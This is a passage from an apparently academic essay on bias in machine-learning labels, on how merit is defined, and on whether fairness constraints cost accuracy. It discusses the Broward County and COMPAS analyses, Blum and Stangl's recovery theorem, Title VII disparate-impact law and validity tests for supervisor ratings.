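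The company could remove the value judgement by turning it into a condition, an approach Alexandrova draws from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. It would say, "If a good employee is someone who meets Ruth's standard, the model is 100 percent accurate." Omar can accept that sentence without accepting Ruth's standard.

Alexandrova thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to choose which condition to study. Researchers also keep making value judgements during the research, for example when psychologists decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks researchers learn about values by studying facts. Psychologists who know how institutions harm orphans have good reason to consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being, and a strict division of labour between scientists and moral philosophers would waste that knowledge.

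Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that a definition can depend on values without making the later research depend on them. Researchers could use the definition that most people in a community accept, or report how many people accept each one. The philosophers or politicians who choose definitions can also consult the researchers, so the researchers' knowledge need not be wasted.

Peters seems right about the accuracy figure, because anyone can check it once the standard is explicit. But a company that promotes people on the model's advice is treating Ruth's standard as the right one. It then needs a reason other than the accuracy figure for preferring her standard to Omar's.

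Sometimes the company can avoid choosing between the managers' standards. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a finding holds on every definition in dispute. Suppose a second model is right about only 50 of the 70 people the managers agree on, and agrees with each manager on 15 of the other 30. It is 65 percent accurate by either standard. The model that copies Ruth is 100 percent accurate by her standard and 70 percent by Omar's, so it is the better model by both. The check cannot rank a model that copies Ruth against one that copies Omar, because each is more accurate by the standard of the manager it copies.

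Labels can still be biased if merit is relative to a standard. If Ruth marks down ten women who meet her own standard, those ten labels are wrong, and a model that copies her labels is 90 percent accurate by that standard. Prejudice in the standard itself is harder to criticise on this view. Suppose a manager sincerely believes that good employees play golf with clients. Labels that favour golfers match his standard exactly. Someone who believes in a hidden fact about merit can say that the manager is mistaken about who is good, but someone who thinks merit is relative to a standard has to object that the standard is unfair or unlawful. The accuracy figure does not support that objection.

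### Values in predictions of plain facts

Values can enter a model through the choice of a standard of merit. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that no algorithm used in decisions about people can be free of values, even in principle. Any set of data fits more than one conclusion, so a developer needs another reason to choose between models, such as a preference for the simpler one. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that such preferences are not neutral.

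The sleeping pill Ambien is one of Johnson's examples. Its trials did not account for average differences in how men and women metabolise drugs, and the approved version had the same recommended dose for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Treating all patients alike simplified the analysis but took men as the norm.

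Johnson's other main argument is that any prediction may be wrong, and how sure one needs to be depends on how much harm an error would do. An image recognition program that spots people with 75 percent accuracy is good enough to switch on the lights in an office, but not to use in a self-driving car. Johnson concludes that "there's no such thing as accuracy neat".

These arguments do not imply that every accuracy figure depends on values. Whether a shape was a person is a fact, so the 75 percent is a definite figure, although values determine whether it is high enough. The amount of Ambien in a woman's blood does not depend on anyone's values either, even if the decision not to study women separately did. But for a model that identifies good employees, somebody has to make a value judgement about what counts as good before anyone can measure its accuracy.

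Johnson argues that developers don't avoid value judgements by reporting only a probability and leaving the decision to a judge or an employer, because risk scores influence judges' rulings and most systems go on to classify people anyway. Merit poses a simpler difficulty, because it isn't a definite event like repaying a loan. A 0.7 probability that someone is a good employee has no clear meaning until somebody says what a good employee is.

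### Who may set the standard

On a third view, the main question is who has the right to choose the standard for merit, because disagreement about merit will not go away. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when it has several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They distinguish disputes about how to measure one agreed understanding from disputes about which understanding to adopt. The second kind is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that expressing such disputes mathematically makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

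Ruth and Omar disagree about values, so a more careful count of sales would not settle their disagreement. The main question about the model that copies Ruth is then how her standard came to apply to everyone. If she is head of sales, and the company consulted its staff and told them how it would judge them, they have some reason to accept the results. But if a developer used Ruth's verdicts because they happened to be in the files, the company is judging 100 people by one manager's preferences without anyone having decided that it should.

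Alexandrova calls the two faults in that second case "imposition", which is using a standard that the people under study have good reason to reject, and "inattention", which is failing to notice that one has made a value judgement. As a remedy, she proposes that the standard be discussed by panels including scholars with different approaches, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected.

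She gives a partial precedent. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public what a measure of national well-being should contain. The resulting measure included happiness and life satisfaction, along with facts such as life expectancy and educational achievement. The office settled many disputes by including as much as it could. A company could publish a similar list for its staff, but a model that ranks applicants has to combine everything on it into one score. Ruth and Omar could both approve the list and still disagree about the weights.

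A fair procedure can also produce a bad standard. For example, the staff might vote for golf as the standard. So the third view does not really compete with the other two. People who believe in a hidden fact about merit still need a way to settle disputes about it, and people who think merit is relative to a standard need someone to choose the standard.

### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

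Ruth and Omar apply their standards mechanically. If everyone did, a company could write down its standard, ask people only for the facts and work out the verdicts itself. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same labels as asking people for a verdict.

The researchers invented four codes that each prohibited three features. The dress code ruled out high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts. The other codes covered school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people label every item under each condition. In all, they recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

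In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a participant answered yes to any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that participant. In the normative condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it and then indicated which features justified their answer. Since the code depended only on the features, one would expect the two sets of labels to match.

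The share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. The share was usually higher in the descriptive condition. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of the individual meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments.

Participants in the normative condition had more context, since they knew the clothes were for an office or school. The researchers therefore gave another group the same context with the three factual questions. This group's labels still differed from the normative ones, and for meals and dogs the context did not significantly change the factual answers.

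Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a participant thinks a skirt is short with probability *p*. If a wrongful accusation costs *a* and a missed violation costs *m*, accusing someone is worthwhile only when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

The threshold for finding a violation is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if a wrongful accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation. In the second case, a participant who is 60 percent sure will say that the skirt is short but does not break the rule. This applies Johnson's argument about mistakes to the people who produce the labels. The written code left out how sure to be before finding a violation, which is part of the standard.

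The researchers also trained models on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for new items. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate in all four settings and more often reported violations that people had not found. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 percent label noise to the training data or removing 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by about 2 percent, while training the smaller one on normative labels raised it by 5.5 percent, although results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

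These accuracy figures depend on the labels chosen as the standard. The researchers tested against normative labels because they wanted to automate people's judgements about violations. An employer who thought those judgements were too lenient could have tested against the descriptive labels, which would probably have reversed the ranking of the models.

The gaps may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. Part of the difference could also come from how they combined the factual answers, since one careless yes out of three counted as a violation. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because participants in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. The study concerned breaches of simple rules, and the gap could be reversed for merit, because people asked whether an applicant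 deserves a place might give the benefit of the doubt by saying yes.

### Cofone's "normative facts"

In the draft's introduction, Cofone calls output variables proxies for "normative facts", a term the draft uses only once and does not define. Other passages suggest each of the three views in turn. Cofone writes that data on whether someone will be a good employee do not exist, which makes merit sound like a hidden fact that nobody has recorded. Cofone also writes that social objectives cannot be expressed as mathematical functions, and that the choice of output variable reflects the priorities of whoever makes it. Finally, Cofone treats "whose version of accuracy governs the system" as a central question and wants the people affected to help choose the criterion.

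Cofone's analogy between merit and ordinary facts holds for how developers train and test a model, since they rely on a stand-in whether the target is reoffending or merit. It does not hold for the size and direction of the error. Arrest records either overstate or understate a group's offending, even if nobody can find out which. Resemblance to past hires has no such error as a measure of merit until someone sets a standard for merit. By Ruth's standard, hiring records might undervalue the people who sell most, while by Omar's they might undervalue those who help their colleagues. Cofone can say both that every version of accuracy is somebody's choice and that a hiring model is inaccurate about merit only if the draft specifies the standard.

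Defining the quality would solve most of this problem. A normative fact could then be that a person meets a stated standard, as in "by Ruth's standard, this saleswoman is a good employee." The standard would have to specify what counts, how much weight each factor gets, the cut-off and how to handle doubtful cases. The company should also say who chose the standard and on what authority. Whether someone meets it is then close to an ordinary fact, and the company can estimate how wrong a label is about it.

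The definition leaves open whether the standard is a good one. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) similarly distinguish descriptive accuracy from normative correctness. A security camera can record a robbery accurately even though the robbery is wrong, and a camera that blurred out wrongdoing would be a worse security camera. In the same way, a model can be a perfect record of what Ruth values. If Omar objects to those values, he would need to argue with Ruth, and he could still accept all of the model's test results.

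## Whether fairness costs accuracy when the labels are biased

A model can agree with biased labels less often and still be right more often, as in the example of the invented company's two hiring models. Researchers often say that making a model fairer makes it less accurate, but their evidence is usually a fall in measured accuracy. When the labels are biased, the real loss of accuracy may be smaller than the measured loss, or there may be none, depending on whose predictions the fairness requirement changes.

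### The cost of fairness in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) stated the claim precisely for decisions about jailing defendants before trial. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of jailing one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Jailing a defendant has an average net benefit of *p* − *c*, so the policy with the greatest total benefit jails everyone whose *p* is at least *c* and releases everyone else.

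This policy has one cut-off for all defendants. A requirement such as equal jailing rates for Black and white defendants generally needs a different cut-off for each group. The court then releases some people who are riskier than others it jails, which reduces public safety.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for three fairness requirements and estimated the resulting loss from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Every policy they compared jailed 30 percent of defendants. The policy with a single cut-off jailed 39 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. The table shows the effect of adding each requirement.

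| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of jailed defendants whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal jailing rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal jailing rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

There is also a more general reason to expect a loss. A constraint removes some of the available models, and the best remaining model cannot outperform the best of the original set. This is guaranteed only for the quantity the developer maximises. Here, "violent crime" means an arrest for a violent crime within two years, so the losses in the table are measured in recorded arrests. The loss measured in actual crimes could be larger or smaller, depending on which offenders the police miss and whom they arrest wrongly.

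### Cofone's reply

Cofone calls the general trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth. Developers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the output variable. If that variable is biased, a fairness constraint that lowers the predictions' agreement with it may raise their agreement with the decision criterion. A fall in measured accuracy therefore does not show that fairness makes predictions less accurate by that criterion.

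This is a valid argument against the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy. It does not show that fairness can usually be achieved without losing accuracy, and Cofone concedes in a footnote that a constraint may correct the bias too little or too much.

Cofone adds a separate argument from research by Emily Black and others on "model multiplicity". Developers can almost always find several models with about the same measured accuracy that treat groups differently, so a company that kept the first good model it trained can often reduce a disparity without lowering measured accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem about jailing, which compares the best possible policies. The few companies that already have the best possible model would have to give up some measured accuracy to reduce a disparity.

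According to Cofone, there is a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy only if the definition of fairness does not itself require accuracy, the output variable closely tracks what it stands for, and the output variable is unbiased. Cofone's example is a model that detects skin cancer from photographs, with biopsy results as labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with lighter skin have melanoma, compared with 10 of 1,000 with darker skin, and the model identifies all 110. If it had to flag equal numbers in both groups, it could flag 100 in each, causing 90 needless biopsies, or 10 in each, missing 90 cancers.

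Cofone considers such cases uncommon but does not count them. Loan repayments and missed court dates are also fairly reliable records, so the conditions may hold more often than the draft implies. Even then, fairness need not reduce accuracy. If the labels are correct and each group contains 250 good applicants, a perfect model already selects 250 from each, so requiring equal selection rates does not make it less accurate.

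### Equal error rates can lower accuracy

Cofone argues that some definitions of fairness "incorporate" accuracy and so cannot conflict with it. The main example is equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same false positive and false negative rates in each group. But this limits only how much the error rates differ between groups, not how high they are. A company that tossed a coin for each applicant would reject half of the good applicants and accept half of the others in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 50 percent.

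Requiring equalized odds can also make a useful model worse. Suppose the labels are correct, but CVs reveal more about group A, perhaps because its members have worked for better-known employers. The model has error rates of 5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If the company cannot get better information about group B, it can equalise the error rates only by making more mistakes about group A. Accuracy falls to 85 percent, and nobody in group B gains. The Broward County estimates show a similar effect in real data for equal false positive rates, which are one of the two conditions of equalized odds.

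Predictive parity, Cofone's other main example, requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. A company could satisfy it by accepting one outstanding applicant from each group and rejecting the other 498 good ones.

Biased labels also distort the error rates. Measured against the invented company's records, even a perfect model has a false positive rate of zero in group A and 29 percent (100/350) in group B. It would therefore fail equalized odds, while a model that copies the records would pass.

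### Noisy labels hide part of the cost

Cofone's condition about reliability is also doubtful. Cofone argues that if the output variable is only loosely related to the criterion, changing predictions for fairness may not reduce accuracy much, because accuracy was low to begin with. That is true of a model that predicts no better than chance, since it has no accuracy to lose. But a model can be accurate even if the labels used to test it are noisy.

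Random label errors make the trade-off between fairness and accuracy look smaller but don't remove it. When the careless clerk reversed one label in ten, models with true accuracies of 95 and 90 percent scored 86 and 82 percent. A fairness constraint that lowered true accuracy by five points would therefore appear to lower it by four.

### Selecting 100 more people from group B

Cofone's case is strongest when the labels are biased. The model that copies the invented company's records selects 250 people from group A and 150 from group B. Its measured accuracy is 100 percent and its true accuracy is 90 percent. Suppose the company now requires equal selection rates (demographic parity) and raises the number selected from group B to 250.

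The 100 extra people must come from the 350 whom the records mark as not good. Selecting them contradicts 100 labels, so measured accuracy falls to 90 percent whoever they are. True accuracy depends on how many of them are good. If that number is *g*, the company corrects *g* mistakes and makes 100 − *g* new ones:

true accuracy = (900 + *g* − (100 − *g*)) / 1,000 = (800 + 2*g*) / 1,000

| Who the extra 100 people are | Good people among them | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
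|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those the records missed | 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Half of them good | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Drawn at random from the 350 | About 29 | 90% | About 86% |
| None of them good | 0 | 90% | 80% |

Parity therefore improves true accuracy only if more than half of the added people are good. The company cannot tell this from its own figures, because measured accuracy and selection rates are the same in every row.

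Doing better than chance requires some information about whom the records missed. Most models produce scores, so the company could lower the cut-off for group B and take the next 100 people. This works well if the records missed good people at random, because those people will still resemble the ones marked as good and score higher than the rest of their group. But if the records missed a particular kind of person, such as everyone without a degree, the model will score those people low and the extra places will go to others.

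The effect on accuracy also depends on how the company reaches parity. If it selected only 150 people from group A, it would reject another 100 good applicants, and true accuracy would fall to 80 percent. If it has exactly 400 jobs, it must take 200 people from each group, which means replacing 50 good people from group A with 50 from group B. True accuracy stays at 90 percent if all 50 replacements are good, and it cannot rise because the original 400 choices were all good. Parity would not get the company better employees, but it would share the jobs more equally between two equally good groups, which may be reason enough to adopt it.

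The company also has to know in which direction the labels are biased. If bias reversal has made group B look better in the records than it is, selecting even more of its members could add to the error.

### When a constraint recovers the right model

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a model trained under a fairness constraint can pick the right people even though no one knows which labels are wrong. Equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of positively labeled people from each group, works best in their analysis.

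Suppose that CVs show each applicant's group and whether the applicant is good, but not whose label is wrong. In the original records, 150 of the 250 good applicants in group B, or 60 percent, have a positive label. A model that accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 will accept all 250, and the company needs no constraint. Now suppose the records miss 150 of these applicants instead of 100, so that only 40 percent have a positive label. The model cannot tell which good applicants were mislabeled, so it scores them all below 0.5 and rejects them.

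| Training | Selected from A | Selected from B | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a constraint | 250 | 0 | 90% | 75% |
| With equal opportunity | 250 | 250 | 85% | 100% |

Equal opportunity rules out the unconstrained model, which accepts everyone with a positive label in group A and nobody with one in group B. The company could satisfy the constraint by rejecting everyone in both groups, but that would contradict 350 labels, while accepting all the good applicants contradicts only 150. Because the labels in group A are correct, fitting them under the constraint makes the model accept the good applicants in group B too. Compared with the unconstrained model, measured accuracy falls by 5 points and true accuracy rises by 25.

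Blum and Stangl's theorem also covers cases in which even the best possible model makes mistakes. Let *r* be group B's share of the applicants, *η* the best model's error rate and *ν* the share of group B's positive labels that the records turn negative. If this is the only bias, equal opportunity recovers the best model when:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

In the example, *r* is 0.5, *η* is 0 and *ν* is 0.6, so the left side is 0.4. If group B made up 80 percent of applicants and the records missed 70 percent of its good people, the left side would be −0.12. The company would then get the highest measured accuracy under the constraint by rejecting everyone.

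The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The best model must select the same share of each group and make mistakes equally often in each, which implies that the groups are equally qualified. Group A's labels must be correct. In group B, every truly positive case must have the same chance of a wrong label, regardless of the person's features. This assumption fails if recruiters mainly overlooked people without degrees. The company also needs unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of data, but the best model must still be fair to begin with.

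Other constraints do worse in Blum and Stangl's analysis. Equalized odds fails when labels are biased, because a perfect model appears to make more false positive errors in group B. They also call demographic parity inadequate, but their counterexample concerns data from which some people are missing. If half of group B's good applicants never entered the data, a perfect model would select a third of those who remained, compared with half of group A, and so would violate parity. This objection does not apply when everyone is in the data but some people are mislabeled. In the example above, requiring equal selection rates leads to the same perfect model as equal opportunity.

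### Simulations and a dataset with two sets of labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on simulated people whose true labels were unrelated to a protected trait. They trained several models, some with fairness constraints, on a biased version of the labels. The fairer models sometimes scored lower when tested on the biased labels. On the true labels, the same models were more accurate than one trained without regard to fairness, and their lead grew as the training labels became more biased.

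Wick and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on assuming the groups are equal. They repeated the test on the COMPAS data, treating recorded reoffending as the truth and adding bias to it. The recorded rates differ between the groups in these data, and fairness lowered accuracy until the added bias was large enough, then raised it. An employer or court considering parity therefore has to judge whether label bias accounts for more of the gap between groups than any real difference does.

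In another test, Wick and colleagues made positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data. Two standard fairness methods then overcompensated, favouring the protected group and losing accuracy. A method that equalised selection rates between groups in a separate, representative, unlabelled sample avoided the problem. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits these experiments and argues that bias from missing people and bias from wrong labels need separate treatment, because giving some training cases more weight corrected only for the missing people.

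Fairness constraints may also improve accuracy by keeping models from fitting biased labels too closely. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) gives this explanation for its finding that, on two standard datasets with biased training labels, models with fairness constraints were sometimes more accurate than those without.

All of these experiments use bias that researchers generated with a formula. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, instead collected biased labels from people. They used a dataset of high school students that included their study habits, free time and exam results. Participants saw a limited description of each student and predicted the student's grade. A pilot study had found that participants were biased against boys. The exam results serve as the fair labels and the participants' predictions as the biased ones. Every student took the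 exam, so no fair labels are missing, whereas hiring records lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) reports an experiment that trained models on the predictions and tested them on the exam results. Some methods that do well in the usual tests did not do well in this one. One possible reason, suggested by the case of the 1,000 applicants, is that a method can equalise two groups without finding the people whom the biased labels underrate. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) concludes that tests based on a single definition of fairness are not enough.

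The dataset has only 856 students, which limits how precisely it can rank methods. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) included it in a comparison of ten fairness methods and noted that some bias probably remains in the exam results too.

### Fairness constraints on the COMPAS data

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) use real court data to argue against the trade-off. They apply causal inference, a family of methods for separating the effect of one factor from those of others, to the COMPAS dataset and conclude that the data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS increase it. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement of the article, Cofone puts the increase at about 20 percent. The article also reports that fairness constraints do not necessarily make recidivism predictions less accurate.

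The reliability of a causal estimate from court records depends on how well it accounts for differences between defendants, and the records omit much that could matter, such as a person's job or family circumstances. The conclusion about accuracy is also limited, because the COMPAS data can show that a fairness constraint only slightly reduces agreement with police records, but not that it improves predictions of actual reoffending.

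Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on the claim that rearrest data exaggerate racial disparities. That claim is well supported for drug offences but much less so for violent crime, the outcome Corbett-Davies and colleagues used in their estimates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's article therefore does not refute those estimates.

### An identity linking accuracy and unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and two ways in which such scores can be unfair. With miscalibration, people from different groups who have the same score have positive labels at different rates. With imbalance, people from different groups who have the same label receive different scores on average. For a yes-or-no label, the two are linked:

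miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(group B | *Y* = 1) − P(group B | *Y* = 0)]

The terms on the left are weighted sums, with the most weight where both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between score and label. The bracket is group B's share of the people with positive labels minus its share of those with negative labels. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget". A more accurate model has a smaller budget, so a constraint that lowers accuracy increases the budget. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other.

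The identity is consistent with Corbett-Davies and colleagues, because reducing one kind of unfairness can still lower accuracy. The identity also sums positive and negative terms, so a total of zero may mean two kinds of unfairness cancel out.

A more serious limit is that every term is based on the recorded labels. In the invented company's original records, group B makes up 37.5 percent of the people marked as good and 58.3 percent of the others, so the bracket is −0.208. The model that copies the records has no error against them, so its unfairness budget is zero, even though it rejects 100 good applicants from group B.

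Take a model that separates good applicants from the rest without error. To be calibrated to the records, it must give good applicants a score of 0.8 (400/500) and everyone else zero. Its mean squared error is 0.08 and its budget is about −0.017. By this measure, the perfect model is less fair than the one that reproduces the company's mistakes. Elzayn and Goldin list mismeasured labels among the limitations of their approach.

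### Whether fairness is the right question

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects to the whole debate and argues that fairness is a property of an entire decision system, including the institution, the officials who act on the scores and the chance to appeal. On this view, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not yet committed.

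Narayanan thinks attention to bias in hiring tools has distracted from whether the tools work. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. In one outside test, a video interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score after the testers added a bookshelf to the background. If a tool cannot tell good employees from others, equal selection rates do not reduce its accuracy. Equal rates also do not help applicants who resent having to perform for a machine that measures nothing relevant.

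Some hiring algorithms are better. The one in Cowgill's experiment picked software engineers who were more productive. A company with such a tool still has to choose a model and a cut-off, and it needs to know which good applicants it is rejecting. Narayanan's point about institutions does not make that information less useful.

Narayanan's textbook with Barocas and others describes fairness measures as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination but that developers should never treat as constraints to satisfy. Using the measures as diagnostics fits the evidence better than using them as targets. The gap in the invented company's selection rates, for example, is a good reason to investigate its records, but not to add people at random. The rule against constraints may be too strict, though, since enforcing equal opportunity does recover the right model when Blum and Stangl's assumptions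 hold.

### "Equally effective" alternatives in employment law

The choice of accuracy measure can decide a lawsuit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law against employment discrimination, lets applicants challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, known as disparate impact, even if the employer intended no harm. Under 1978 federal guidelines, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of disparate impact. The model that copies the invented company's records selects 30 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A, a ratio of three-fifths.

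The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Many employers do this with a validation study, which compares scores with a measure of job performance, such as supervisor ratings. If the measure is biased, a biased test can pass, as Barocas and Selbst feared. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should examine the performance measure for bias, especially when groups differ on it. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because the supervisors had rated workers by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. Applicants can therefore challenge the label as well as the test.

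Even if the employer proves its case, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Cofone notes that courts and agencies have said the alternative must be equally or comparably effective. Because fairness constraints often do not reduce accuracy, Cofone infers that employers have no business justification for rejecting them. But a court must decide whether the particular alternative is effective, which depends on how effectiveness is measured.

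Suppose the applicants propose a model that selects exactly the 250 good people in each group. Measured against the company's records, this model is 90 percent accurate and the existing model is 100 percent accurate. A court that trusted the records would consider the alternative less effective, even though it would get the company 100 more good employees. To win, the applicants need evidence of which people the records mislabel. General evidence that past hiring was biased would not be enough, because a model that added the wrong 100 people would have the same selection rates and the same measured accuracy.

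Title VII also restricts how an employer can reach parity. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the company's groups were racial, it probably could not keep its model and lower the cut-off for group B. Blum and Stangl's theorem raises the same difficulty, because it allows a separate rule for each group. Training a new model on a better label, with one cut-off for everyone, is much easier to defend.

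The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later told its staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. Some states have added their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups.

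Leaving enforcement to private lawsuits makes a biased label harder to expose. The commission can demand an employer's records while it investigates a charge, but applicants who sue usually have to defeat the employer's motion to dismiss before they can see the performance data.

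## Testing and correcting a label

An employer can check its labels for bias before it faces a lawsuit. Several methods can help, and they differ mainly in what the user must know about the decision criterion. Some require only careful thought about what the label records. Others require several imperfect measures, an assumption about how the errors arise, or better labels for a small sample of people.

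### The oracle test

The oracle test is a thought experiment in which an oracle predicts the label perfectly for every new case. The test is to identify what would still be worrying about acting on those predictions. Any remaining worries come from the label or the decision itself, while a better model could remove the others.

A model that perfectly predicted past hiring decisions would reject every woman whom prejudiced recruiters would have rejected. One that perfectly predicted medical spending would still give equal scores to Black and white patients who were not equally ill. One that perfectly predicted pneumonia deaths would rate asthmatic patients as low risk, because they usually survive, so a hospital that followed it might send them home. A label such as a skin cancer biopsy result raises far fewer of these concerns, so the developer can concentrate on the model's mistakes.

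The test needs no data, so a company can use it before building anything. It can detect a biased label, but it cannot measure or correct the bias, and it works only if somebody thinks of the problem.

### Seven kinds of validity, applied to supervisor ratings

Jacobs and Wallach offer a more systematic set of checks, starting with reliability (whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed) and followed by seven kinds of construct validity. Their examples are computational systems, but the checks also suit supervisor ratings, which many employers use as labels.

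A company can check reliability by having managers rate the same work again a few weeks later. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters because it matters less for quantitative models. It matters a great deal for ratings, because two supervisors of the same worker often disagree.

Face validity means that the results look plausible. If a manager rates every employee four out of five, or gives the lowest rating to the employee all the customers ask for, something is probably wrong. This check is subjective, and someone who shares the manager's prejudice will find prejudiced ratings plausible.

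Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole quality and nothing else, and it has three parts. First, the company has to say what it means by good work, since managers may understand it differently. Second, the rating should reflect everything that belongs to good work in that sense and leave out what does not, such as likeability. Third, the rating has to combine its components properly. If a form averages punctuality and sales, perfect punctuality can make up for poor sales, which may not be what the company wants.

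Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same quality. Managers' ratings agree only loosely with measured output, but the output figures are flawed too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly tested measure gives a false sense of security. For example, COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests. Ratings and promotions may likewise agree because the same managers decide both.

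Discriminant validity means that the measure does not pick up other qualities. A rating should not depend on whether the employee and the manager went to the same school. But a measure should still correlate with qualities related to the one it measures. Jacobs and Wallach note that a measure of socioeconomic status with no correlation with race would be suspicious in the United States, because the two are related. If a company has trained one group better, its ratings should reflect the resulting difference in skill.

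A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes that were not used to create it. For instance, highly rated sales staff should have more returning customers. If women have more returning customers than men with the same rating, managers may be underrating women. A measure has hypothesis validity if it fits accepted theories about the quality it is meant to measure. Most people get better at a job during their first few months, so ratings that stay flat over that period are doubtful.

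Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe how value-added scores led teachers to concentrate on the tests, and how one such system consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils. If a company fires people for low ratings, its staff have a reason never to contradict a manager, and the ratings may then partly measure obedience.

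These checks can detect bias but do not correct it. They also lead to a judgement about how biased a label is, rather than a pass or a fail. A company that runs them only on its staff as a whole could easily miss a bias against one group.

### Coston's falsification test

A good model's scores may correlate with race, because unequal schooling can make success itself correlate with race. It is hard to decide how much correlation is too much. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a relative standard in which a model should predict its intended outcomes better than an outcome it must not predict. The test has four steps.

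1. Choose one or more permitted outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as race.
2. Calibrate the model's scores to each outcome separately, using data set aside for the purpose. One curve turns a score into a probability of high grades, and another turns the same score into a probability of being white.
3. Calculate the loss for each person and outcome. Coston mainly uses log loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to what turned out to be true. It is 0.22 for a probability of 80 percent and 1.61 for a probability of 20 percent.
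4. Compare the losses. With one permitted outcome, this means testing whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the larger loss. With several, it means ranking the losses for each person and testing whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse than it would by chance.

A model passes if it predicts the forbidden outcome less accurately, by a margin larger than chance would explain. A model that does not pass may be tracking the forbidden outcome, or the sample may be too small to tell, so Coston treats this result as inconclusive.

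Coston tried the test on American law school data, with a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permitted outcomes for 45.7 percent of people and better than all three for 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91 percent of people. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed.

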